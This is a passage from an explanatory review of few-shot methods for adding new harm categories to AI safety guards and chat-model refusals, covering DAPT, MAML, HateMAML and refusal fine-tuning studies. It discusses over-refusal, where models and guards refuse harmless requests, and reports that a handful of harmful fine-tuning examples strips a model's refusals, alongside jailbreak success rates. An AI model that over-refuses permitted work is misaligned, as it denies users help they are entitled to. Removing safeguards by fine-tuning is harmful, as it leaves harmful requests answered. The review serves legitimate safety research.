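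But the method did little for the rarest categories. In a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, only 11 of 12,833 training posts were labelled as racism. Borrowing data raised macro F1 on this dataset from 8.3% to 12.8%, mostly because the classifier got better at recognising ordinary and obscene posts. F1 for racism rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%, and F1 for xenophobia fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. A developer who looked only at the average would think the rare categories had improved too.

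DAPT borrows labels from other rules within one dataset. All the rules use the same question and answer scale, so a borrowed label still makes sense under the new rule. Hangya and Fraser use datasets whose labels have different meanings, and they rely on the model's parameters to carry over a general sense of abuse. Meta-learning goes further by training the model's starting parameters specifically for quick adaptation. Neither team examined which of the model's internal features the categories shared.

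### When the nearest category misleads

Borrowed data can also make a classifier worse on the new category (negative transfer). In Hangya and Fraser's experiments, macro F1 on English misogyny fell from 57.3% to 47.8%, although one of the old datasets has a label for sexism. On Italian misogyny it rose from 60.3% to 67.0%. They don't explain the fall, but differing definitions are one possible cause.

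The results on HateCheck, a set of tests for particular weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers, show that borrowing made the classifier better at recognising abusive language but worse at recognising acceptable mentions of the same subjects. Its score on derogatory remarks rose from 45.2% to 62.0%. On harmless sentences that mention a protected group, its score fell from 27.1% to 9.6%, and on replies that quote or mention hate speech to oppose it, from 8.3% to 4.4%.

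A new safety rule can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer's cybersecurity rule allows people to test devices they own, and a new rule forbids help with bypassing the safety limits on insulin pumps, whoever owns the pump. The five new examples mention firmware, passwords and authentication. So do the most similar old examples, many of which are acceptable because the user owns the device. DAPT would train on 100 examples in which ownership matters and five in which it doesn't. Its published tests were unlikely to reveal this failure, because the rules in each task came from a single dataset with shared conventions.

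Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested how well similarity to moderated posts predicts that a post is unsafe on the social network Bluesky. From the posts that Bluesky's moderators had not acted on, they took 1,000 that most resembled moderated ones. Human annotators judged 34.6% of these unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Similarity was therefore a good way to find candidates for review, but a classifier that copied the label of the nearest moderated post would have been wrong about nearly two-thirds of them. The true share of unsafe posts among close matches is probably higher, because the sample excluded posts that Bluesky had already acted on.

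A classifier can also keep applying the boundary it learned under one policy when it is tested on another. Piao and colleagues trained image guards on one of five policies, ranging from very permissive to very strict, and tested them on the other four. A guard fine-tuned on the most permissive policy, which allowed every image, labelled everything safe and scored zero on the others. Training on the strictest policy sharply lowered accuracy on the two most permissive ones.

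### What later guards borrow

Some later guards look up similar examples each time they classify a request, instead of training on them once. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Meta. This guard retrieves the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples from a library, and a fine-tuned language model compares the request with all four. The developer can add examples to the library within minutes or hours, while retraining takes days or weeks.

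The guard's original 7,050 examples were not enough for unfamiliar data, however. On a new collection of prompts for image generators, its AUPRC was 0.229 with those examples alone and 0.791 after Chen and colleagues added up to 1,691 from the new sources. Some of that gain may reflect differences in style, since the safe items in the new collection were captions from a photo dataset and the unsafe ones were prompts. But the result suggests that even a guard designed to borrow data needs some examples from the new category, and this test used far more than five.

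A guard's accuracy also depends on what it compares. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built a guard for posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that stir up hostility between men and women. It retrieves similar past cases and labels each post by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the guard compared the original posts, its precision and recall were between 65% and 69%. When it instead compared the risky phrases, main claim and type of expression that another model had extracted from each post, both rose to between 85% and 88%. Lu and colleagues then added exceptions to the policy, which changed the correct labels of a fifth of the posts. After they updated the labels of the stored cases, average recall fell by about one point, compared with 12 points for Class-RAG. But the guard had 40,000 labelled cases, and the extraction model had trained on 100,000 annotated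 posts, so the method offers little to a developer who has almost no labels.

Developers can also generate examples close to the boundary. Balashankar and colleagues ruled this out as too costly to repeat for every new rule, but it has since become common. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they violated one category but not a closely related one. For example, a text about setting a house on fire while people sleep might count as violence but not kidnapping. The guard had to answer yes when asked about the first category and no when asked about the second. On a separately designed set of categories, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1%, and adding 4.4 million generated examples raised it to 84.4%. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, while precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. The same language models generated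 both the training and the test examples, which may have made the test easier.

*SafetyPairs* (2025) applies a similar idea to images by editing an unsafe image just enough to make it safe. Adding the edited images helped classifiers that had only 2 to 32 original examples per class, presumably because the two images in each pair differ mainly in whether they are safe.

Misleading vocabulary also causes errors when training data is plentiful. The guards that Alderete and colleagues trained on 29,095 prompts flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. A general model with 8 billion parameters, prompted but not trained for the task, flagged 2% to 3%. It was less accurate than the trained guards on prompts like those in their training data, but better at catching adversarial jailbreaks.

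## HateMAML: meta-learning a starting point for quick adaptation

DAPT, Google's five-example classifier, borrows related data after a new rule appears. A developer can also prepare beforehand, by training a model on many existing categories so that a few examples of the next one will be enough to adapt it. This is meta-learning. HateMAML, a guard classifier for hate speech, uses the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). (Some researchers use meta-learning to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning, which is a different aim.)

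### How MAML works

Ordinary training optimizes parameters to work well as they are, while MAML optimizes them to work well after a little more training. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) treat whole tasks as training examples. For a guard, one task might be to tell fraud requests from harmless ones, and another to do the same for hate speech.

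The developer splits each task's labelled examples in two. The support examples stand in for the handful that a developer would have for a new category. The query examples test the model after it has trained on the support examples. For each task i, the inner step makes a temporary copy of the model and adapts it:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here θ is the shared starting point, Lᵢ is the loss on the support examples, ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. The outer step then changes the starting point to lower the loss of the adapted copies on their query examples:

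θ ← θ − β∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ)

β is a second step size, and the gradient is with respect to the original θ. The developer discards the copies, draws new tasks and repeats. When a new category appears, the developer starts from the final θ and takes the inner step with the few real examples.

Finn and colleagues first tried MAML on sine waves of varying height and phase. A network pretrained on all the waves in the ordinary way had seen contradictory answers for the same input, and it could not fit a new wave from five points. The MAML network fit the new wave even when all five points lay in one half of the range. In a harder test, the model sorted photographs into five new classes after seeing one image of each. Ordinary fine-tuning got 28.9% right and MAML got 48.7%.

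### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two tasks with these losses:

L₁(θ) = ½(θ − 0)²

L₂(θ) = ½ · 9(θ − 10)²

The first task is best solved at θ = 0 and the second at θ = 10, but the second task's loss curve is nine times as steep. To keep the arithmetic simple, support and query examples give the same loss. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The gradient of this sum, θ + 9(θ − 10), is zero at θ = 9, close to the second task's solution.

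Now allow one inner step with α = 0.1. On the first task the step takes θ to 0.9θ, which removes a tenth of the distance to the solution. On the second task the gradient is nine times as large, so the same step removes nine-tenths of the distance. The summed loss after adaptation is

½ · 0.81θ² + ½ · 0.09(θ − 10)²

which is lowest at θ = 1.

Calculating the outer step exactly requires second derivatives, because the effect of the inner step depends on how curved each loss is. First-order MAML leaves out the second derivatives to reduce computation. In this example, it settles at θ = 5.

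| Training method | Starting point θ | Summed loss before adapting | Summed loss after one step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint training | 9 | 45 | 32.85 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 11.25 |
| MAML | 1 | 365 | 4.05 |

One step nearly solves the steep task from any starting point, but the shallow task adapts too slowly for one step to make up for a distant start. MAML therefore places the starting point near the shallow task's solution.

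Before adaptation, though, MAML's starting point is about eight times worse than joint training's, so a developer should not expect a meta-trained guard to work well on a category until it has trained on some examples. MAML's advantage also disappears with many training steps. After 50 steps, the joint starting point reaches a summed loss of about 0.001, but with only five real examples, that much training might make a model memorise them.

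Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, worked out when the advantage is large. For linear models with a mix of slow and quick tasks, they compared the excess loss after adaptation, meaning the loss above the best achievable on each task:

excess loss from joint training ÷ excess loss from MAML ≈ 1 + R² / r

R is the distance between the centre of the slow tasks' solutions and the centre of the quick tasks' solutions, and r measures how widely the slow tasks' solutions are spread. If R² is twice r, joint training leaves three times as much excess loss as MAML. If R² is a tenth of r, it leaves only 10% more. MAML helps most when the slow tasks resemble one another, because one starting point can then be near all of them. Rare harm categories may not resemble one another. For example, a guard might be slow to learn both nuclear weapons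 and a new payment scam, which have little in common. The formula also assumes many more adaptation examples than parameters, the opposite of the few-shot case, so it is only a rough guide here.

### What HateMAML does

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Awal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces HateMAML, a method for languages with few labelled examples of hate speech. Others had already applied MAML to this problem, according to the 2024 review *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection*. HateMAML adds a second query set and a way to train without labels in the target language.

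HateMAML starts from mBERT or XLM-R, two small language models pretrained on text in about 100 languages, and fine-tunes the model on English hate speech. It then meta-trains the model on tasks that each have 32 support examples, 32 query examples and a second query set from a different language or dataset. The outer step lowers the loss on both query sets, which favours changes that help beyond the language in the support examples. HateMAML uses the first-order approximation.

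If the target language has no labelled examples, HateMAML creates its own. A model trained on English labels texts in the target language, and HateMAML keeps about 300 of the labels the model is most confident in, which the paper calls silver labels. It then meta-trains the model on these and some correctly labelled English examples, and uses the improved model to label the texts again. About five rounds of this process were enough.

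This self-supervision has the same weakness as searching traffic with an existing classifier. If the model confidently labels an unfamiliar Turkish insult as harmless, the next round may train on that mistake. Self-supervision also relies on the model already recognising some of the harm, so a guard that has never learned to detect payment scams could not reliably assign silver labels to them.

### What the tests found

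Awal and colleagues used five datasets, mostly of social media posts, and tested on eight languages they treat as low-resource: Arabic, Danish, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. They compared HateMAML with ordinary fine-tuning and with X-MAML, a method from *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer with Meta Learning* (2020). Like HateMAML, X-MAML starts from an English model, but it then meta-trains only on an auxiliary language, one that has labels but is not the target.

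The first experiment used no labels in the target language. The published averages cover nine test sets for some methods and six for others, so the table averages macro F1 over the six languages on which all the methods ran.

| Training | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning on English | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| X-MAML, auxiliary language | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| HateMAML, English and auxiliary language | 0.60 | 0.62 |
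| HateMAML, silver labels | 0.57 | 0.63 |

HateMAML beat fine-tuning on English by a wide margin, but the version with an auxiliary language also had more labelled data. The silver-label version gained about nine points without extra human labels. Without a test of ordinary fine-tuning on the same silver labels, it is unclear how much of that gain came from meta-learning.

The choice of auxiliary language also mattered. With XLM-R, meta-training on Turkish gave 0.65 on Arabic, while meta-training on Greek gave 0.53, about the same as using English alone. On Danish, Greek lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.66. Turkish was the best auxiliary language for Arabic, Danish and Greek, the other three languages in that dataset, although it belongs to a different language family from any of them. A developer choosing by apparent similarity would probably have picked a different language, and could not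 have discovered the mistake without labelled test data.

A second experiment is fairer to ordinary fine-tuning, because both methods trained on the same five languages. Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Turkish were held out. With up to 2,048 training examples per language, HateMAML raised the average F1 on the held-out languages from 0.51 to 0.53 with mBERT and from 0.49 to 0.59 with XLM-R. Awal and colleagues report a 24% gain for XLM-R across all the languages, but fine-tuning was very unstable in that comparison. Even on Spanish, which was in the training data, fine-tuning averaged an F1 of 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.18 across runs, compared with 0.73 and 0.02 for HateMAML. Some fine-tuning runs had probably failed, so much of the 24% may reflect steadier training.

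Labels in the target language helped far more than the choice of method. With mBERT and up to 4,096 examples per language, HateMAML scored 0.56 on Arabic when the training data excluded Arabic and 0.82 when it included Arabic. When trained on all eight languages, HateMAML beat ordinary fine-tuning by only about 0.02 on average (0.73 to 0.71 with mBERT, and 0.74 to 0.72 with XLM-R).

HateMAML had either no labelled examples in the target language or about a thousand or more, so these experiments did not test it with only five. Awal and colleagues also tested the meta-trained model directly, without a further inner step. They therefore did not measure the quick adaptation that MAML is designed for.

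The datasets also share nearly the same task, which is to decide whether a post is hateful or offensive. HateMAML carries an existing category into new languages and sources. Its usefulness for a new harm category, where the task itself changes, is an inference. Awal and colleagues leave to future work meta-training on more varied tasks, such as detecting aggression or identifying the target of an insult.

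### Tests on unseen categories

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest direct test in *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning*. They meta-trained small classifiers on two of three categories (spam, false news about COVID-19 and hate speech), then adapted them to the third with a few examples. Their preferred method was a prototypical network, which averages the embeddings of the support examples in each class and gives a new text the label of the nearest average, with no inner gradient step.

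With false news held out, the AUC was about 0.78. It rose to about 0.82 when a quarter of the training tasks paired harmless texts from one dataset with harmful texts from another, such as spam among ordinary tweets. Fine-tuning on the few examples of false news raised it to about 0.85, compared with 0.76 for a classifier trained only on false news. The gains were smaller for hate speech (0.86 against 0.82) and spam (0.95 against 0.93).

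So data from two categories did help with a third. But some of the gain may have come from the extra data rather than from meta-learning, because the plain classifier wasn't trained on the other two datasets. Singla and colleagues also trained one joint classifier on all three datasets, which did worse than separate ones. They did not try joint training followed by fine-tuning on the new category, the two-stage method that worked for Hangya and Fraser. A different kind of pretraining, which pushed the embeddings of harmful and harmless texts apart, raised the plain classifier's AUC on false news from 0.76 to 0.79 without meta-learning.

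The mixed tasks also led the classifiers to sometimes give high scores to harmless tweets about niche topics, because these looked unlike the harmless training examples. The classifiers had partly learned to detect unusual text, and a guard that did the same would refuse harmless requests.

Miraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *META-IR*, work with chat models and describe their method as meta-learning. They first fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2 7B to reason about the risks of a request before answering or refusing. An inner loop searches through alternative lines of reasoning and scores each by

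R = F(S) · H + S + λI

where S is safety, H is helpfulness and I is the quality of the reasoning. F(S) adjusts how much helpfulness counts according to how safe the answer is, and λ sets the weight of the reasoning. An outer loop changes the model to raise the average score over several families of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request to get past a model's refusals.

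This isn't meta-learning in MAML's sense. The inner loop improves the reasoning for a prompt but does not update the parameters on support examples, and the outer loop does not test adapted copies on query examples. Raising an average score over families is closer to joint training, which settled at θ = 9 in the worked example. The families are also ways of disguising a request, such as role play, rather than harm categories, and Miraj and colleagues report no test on a held-out harm category.

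On Llama, the attack success rate was 8.9%, compared with 28.1% for the strongest comparison method, so the system as a whole seems to work well against jailbreaks. How much the outer loop contributes is less clear. The paper reports that removing meta-learning made the system worse, but its ablation table lists four successive versions, none of which lacks only the outer loop.

No one appears to have published a test of meta-training a chat model to refuse some harm categories and then adapting it to a held-out one with a few examples. The evidence that MAML would help with refusals for a new category is therefore indirect and comes from small classifiers.

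### Too few tasks, or the wrong ones

MAML needs many tasks because each task serves as one training example. The photograph test had 64 training classes, which give about 7.6 million sets of five. A developer with 14 harm categories has only 14 tasks of the form "this category or harmless". Singla and colleagues drew thousands of small training sets from three datasets, but all the sets from one dataset share a single definition of harm, so resampling teaches the model little about how definitions vary.

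MAML can turn into ordinary training when it has only one task. *A (More) Realistic Evaluation Setup for Generalisation of Community Models* (2024) describes MAML trained on GossipCop, a dataset of real and fake news, with the same two labels throughout. When the model kept its final classification layer between tasks, it behaved like a standard classifier and learned features that suited every batch. Resetting that layer each time forced the model to adapt quickly, but the version that kept the layer did better on GossipCop.

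Developers can make more tasks by dividing harm into narrower categories, as the taxonomies with hundreds of categories do, but many of these categories have too few examples to fill both a support set and a query set. Developers could also combine categories, since 19 of them give 11,628 sets of five, although the combinations contain no information about a twentieth category.

The future task also has to resemble the training tasks. Finn and colleagues assume that both come from the same distribution, but a developer cannot sample from the misuses that people will invent next year. If the match is poor, MAML can do worse than joint training. For example, if the worked example had a third task, as slow as the first but with its solution at 10, the loss on that task after one step would be 32.8 from MAML's starting point and 0.4 from joint training's.

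Several methods try to widen the range of tasks they can adapt to. HateMAML's second query set and Singla and colleagues' mixed tasks both reward changes that carry over to other data. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists Robust MAML and XB-MAML as extensions for tasks slightly outside the training distribution, but a truly new kind of misuse might be well outside it. More training on familiar tasks doesn't necessarily help either. When Awal and colleagues raised the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 examples per language, the XLM-R version of HateMAML fell from 0.59 to 0.56 on the held-out languages.

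Before relying on the method, a developer can at least check for a mismatch by holding out each existing category in turn and comparing MAML with joint training after five examples. This would show how well the method extends across known categories.

### Cost and simpler alternatives

Second derivatives take a lot of computation for large models. MAML avoids building the full table of them, which would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, but it still needs an extra backward pass and has to track how each adapted copy depends on the starting point. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-Network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (Du, Li and Yang, 2026) describes a similar computational burden when meta-learning is used to choose training data for language models. Looking ahead by even one training step takes three backward passes for each update of the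 data weights. One team looked eight steps ahead using 64 of Google's AI chips.

First-order MAML avoids most of this by leaving out the second derivatives. In Finn and colleagues' photograph test, that made the network computation about 33% faster and barely changed accuracy, at 48.1% compared with 48.7%. The approximation mattered more in the worked example, where it raised the loss after adaptation from 4.05 to 11.25. Prototypical networks avoid the inner gradient step. A developer could also apply MAML to a small set of LoRA parameters and freeze the rest of the model, although none of the studies above tested this on refusals.

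Joint training may work as well as meta-learning. Hangya and Fraser left meta-learning out of their experiments, citing an earlier finding that it performs about the same as multi-task training. Collins and colleagues mention several image studies in which models trained without an inner loop matched MAML. Some researchers conclude that MAML mostly learns general features, which adaptation then reuses, though other experiments have produced evidence against this. If reuse explains most of the benefit, a few examples of a new harm would mainly select among distinctions the model can already make and teach it few new ones.

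Large language models can also learn from examples in their prompt, without changes to their parameters. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) tested this by adding toxicity as a new category to a system that already had examples of spam and negative sentiment. A small number of examples gave stable performance, and results on the two old categories did not fall. A definition of toxicity helped most when there were very few examples. But toxicity is a common subject in pretraining text, so the model may have used the examples only to identify a category it already knew.

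*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the two approaches more directly, on simulated movement tasks with a limit on unsafe actions. Agents that learned in context from their own earlier attempts adapted safely, while agents trained using MAML with a penalty for unsafe actions did not. This is weak evidence about guards, because controlling a simulated robot is very different from refusing a request.

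Meta-learning may still suit guards that are too small to learn from examples in a prompt. Singla and colleagues' classifiers have about 110 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a modern chat model's, and take little compute to run on every message. A prototypical network can add a category just by storing a new average embedding, whereas a large model with examples in its prompt must reprocess them with each request unless the developer caches that work.

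## Fine-tuning a chat model on a few refusals

HateMAML, DAPT and OpenAI's moderation classifier are all guards. A developer can also fine-tune the chat model itself on a few harmful requests paired with refusals. The number of examples needed depends on the model's earlier training. A model that used to refuse harmful requests, but stopped after further training, may need only one example to start again. A model with no refusal training needs hundreds. Neither result shows how many examples a model that already refuses fraud and malware would need to learn to refuse a new kind of harm.

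### Hundreds of refusals for a model that had none

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned early open-weight models that had no refusal training, each on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. For the safety examples, they took questions from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the questions as instructions and to write safe responses, mostly refusals.

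A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned without safety examples, gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Its scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

But the model also began to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues measured this with 50 prompts from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, the model was overcautious on more than half of them. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests of this kind.

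The phrasing of the examples also mattered. Models trained on questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." If refusals carry over imperfectly from questions to instructions, they may well do so between different kinds of request in the same category.

These models learned to refuse many kinds of harmful requests at once. Bianchi and colleagues did not hold out a harm category to test whether the refusals would extend to it.

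### One refusal for a model that had lost them

Anyone who can fine-tune a chat model can remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues did this to an OpenAI model with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that restoring refusals can cost just as little. They fine-tuned several chat models on 100 harmful questions and answers, then trained each model for ten passes on a single example, a refusal of the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" The table gives the share of the 330 HEx-PHI requests that each model answered harmfully.

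| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Using 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100 made little difference to the recovery. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully, but with ten refusals, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer. When the fine-tuning data also included a useful task, such as writing database queries, the repaired models kept that skill. However, Zhang and colleagues report no results on an over-refusal benchmark such as XSTest.

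Fine-tuning on one refusal brought each model back to about its original level, or slightly better. Mistral had weaker refusals to begin with, and it still answered about one request in six afterwards.

The method for choosing the example also aims at restoration. Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates for the one that minimises the following sum (leaving out a minor term):

average over harmful requests of D(original model, repaired model) + average over ordinary tasks of D(fine-tuned model, repaired model)

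D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two models' answers differ. The first average is lowest when the repaired model responds to harmful requests exactly as the original did. If the original model helped with a new payment scam, the search would therefore favour a repaired model that also helps with it.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery through the gradient, which gives the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. For each weight matrix, the gradient g is also a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

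g = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part is the product of two vectors, and σ gives its size, from largest to smallest. The share of the gradient in the first k parts is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For Llama 3.1, the first 20 parts contain 92% of the gradient, although a large weight matrix could have thousands, so the gradient is called low-rank. Different refusals also push the model in similar directions. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of three general refusals with the average gradient over their whole safety set. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the three scored 0.83 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1, so one refusal would change the model in much the same way as hundreds.

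They also report that harmful fine-tuning pushes the weights in nearly the opposite direction, which would explain why training on a refusal can cancel it. Changing the weights along only the first 20 parts was enough to restore refusals. When they made this change too large, the model started refusing harmless requests.

The low rank is weak evidence by itself, because any short example has a low-rank gradient. Each token adds at most one to the rank of each weight matrix's gradient, so a request and refusal totalling 30 tokens cannot produce a rank above 30, whatever their subject. The overlap is more informative, but Zhang and colleagues give no comparable figure for an unrelated example, such as a recipe. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the number of training steps depends on how many directions matter, not on the model's size. That result is about how quickly a model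 learns its training example, not which other requests it will refuse afterwards.

### Restoring refusals and teaching new ones

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a chat model gives each request an internal harm score between 0 and 1 and refuses anything above 0.5. Malware requests score 0.9 and fraud requests 0.8. Harmful fine-tuning raises the threshold to 0.95, so the model answers both. Fine-tuning on a single malware refusal might lower the threshold back to 0.5, and the model would then refuse fraud requests too, even though that fine-tuning included no fraud examples.

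Suppose requests for help with a new payment scam score 0.3, while a harmless question about payment security scores 0.35. The repaired model answers both, as the original did. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make it refuse both. To teach the new category, training has to raise the scam requests' score above the harmless question's. A malware refusal contains little information about how to do that, although some of its effect may carry over if the two categories share internal features.

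Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable inside a model after harmful fine-tuning has removed its refusals. Restoring refusals may not require training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to copy the original model's refusal direction, a pattern in its activations associated with refusing, into the weights of a fine-tuned version. This requires an original model that already has the refusals.

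### Choosing refusals across categories

Some safety examples may be more useful than others, which matters if a developer can add only a limited number. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* by adding 50 to 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to 20,000 ordinary instructions.

They sorted the examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it, then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. The dataset also contained refusals of harmless requests, including one for research on Kentucky's robbery laws. Such examples may have contributed to the over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues observed.

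Pham and colleagues then tried three ways of covering the harm categories evenly, including stratified and prototypical sampling. Stratified sampling picks the same number of refusals at random from each category. Prototypical sampling picks the most typical refusals in each category, meaning those closest to the category's average embedding.

The third method picks the refusals most similar to labelled examples of each category in *BeaverTails*. The table shows average harm, on a scale from 0 to 4, across 700 harmful requests. Without any safety examples, the average was 2.37.

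| Examples added | Random | Stratified refusals | Prototypical refusals | Refusals similar to *BeaverTails* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The choice of examples mattered most when there were between 100 and 250 of them. With 500, random selection worked nearly as well as the other methods. Over-refusal rose as the number of examples grew.

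The paper's headline result is up to 41% less harm with 0.05% more training data. The 41% matches the fall in harm from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 added examples. But 100 is 0.5% of 20,000, so the paper seems to understate the added data by a factor of ten. The score of 1.39 also comes from a single selection of examples, and the same method did slightly worse with 150. Choosing 100 examples at random reduced harm by 22%.

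With 50 stratified refusals, or three to four per category, harm fell by only 13%, far less than Zhang and colleagues achieved with one refusal. This is probably because Pham and colleagues' main model appears to be the plain Llama 2 7B, without chat training, so despite the paper's title it had few refusals to forget. They also tested both versions of Llama 3. After 100 stratified refusals, average harm was 1.57 for the plain version and 0.70 for the version that Meta had already trained for chat and safety. Some of this gap probably existed beforehand, but the paper gives no starting score for either version.

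These sampling methods also depend on having plenty of examples in each category. Stratified sampling of 150 examples across 14 categories takes about 11 from each, but a developer might have only five for nuclear weapons. Prototypical sampling could make the shortage worse by dropping unusual examples. If four of the five requests were about uranium and one was about a hospital's radiation source, it would probably drop the hospital request first, because the average of the five lies closer to the other four.

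### Covering more features and adding harmless requests

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, tried to cover harm more finely than a list of categories allows. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of features, some of which people can interpret. One feature responds to biological weapons, for example, and another to the legal side of copyright. To find the features related to safety, they gave each feature j a score:

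score(j) = log[p(safety) ÷ (1 − p(safety))] − log[p(general) ÷ (1 − p(general))]

Here p(safety) is the share of prompts in a safety dataset that activate the feature, and p(general) is the share in a general dataset. Any feature with a positive score counts as safety-related. The method then repeatedly selects the prompt that adds the most new safety features per word. Dividing by the number of words stops it from favouring prompts just because they are long.

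A feature that appears in very few prompts counts as much as a common one, so the method should cover rare harms better than random sampling does. The 1,200 prompts it selected covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labelled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. But it selected them from about 19,000 prompts, so it saves training time without reducing the work of collecting examples. It also can't select examples of a new payment scam if the dataset contains none.

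To decide how many examples to use, Li and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They tested it on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
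| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Most of the improvement came before 1,000 examples. Over-refusal hardly changed, since the difference between 11.4% and 12.2% is four prompts out of 500. The table starts at 600 examples, so it doesn't show the effect of using five or fifty.

Li and colleagues then added harmless requests that sound harmful, paired with helpful answers. One model rewrote each request until a guard flagged it, and another checked that the request was still harmless. With 1,200 examples of each kind, over-refusal dropped from 12.0% to 1.4%, and unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%.

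These test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, which made the test easier. On five outside benchmarks, the model trained on both harmful and harmless requests refused an average of 28% of harmless requests, compared with 56% for a model trained on 2,400 harmful requests alone. However, the mixture raised the average rate of unsafe answers on outside tests from 2.1% to 4.4%.

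For a rare category, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones may therefore be as useful as more refusals, and they are often easier to collect. For example, a radiographer can write questions about disposing of old equipment without access to secret information.

The wording of the refusals can also cause over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) splits refusals into a stock statement that the model will not help and an explanation of why. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe. The stock statements had led models to rely on superficial cues in the request.

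### Failures that an average can hide

A developer adding a rare category needs to know how the model handles that category, but these experiments mostly measured harm across whole test sets. Bianchi and colleagues used separate test sets for hate speech and physical safety, but acknowledged they didn't know whether their models were more harmful in particular categories. Pham and colleagues used test requests from 14 categories and reported averages over all of them.

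Zhang and colleagues' table has a row for each harm category, but the category is that of the single refusal used for training, not of the test requests. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered 95.2% of all the test requests. Training on one refusal about malware reduced this to 16.4%, one about fraud to 3.0% and one about illegal activity to 0.6%. General refusals reduced it the most, to between 0% and 0.3%. The table does not give separate results for malware requests.

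The remaining 16.4% is 54 requests out of 330. With 30 requests per category, the model could have failed on about five in every category or on nearly all the requests in two. The lowest unsafe rate in Li and colleagues' table, 0.70%, is 14 prompts out of 2,000. If a category had only 14 prompts in the test, the model could fail on all of them and the overall rate could still be 0.70%. Rates can vary widely between categories, as they did in Kumar and colleagues' results.

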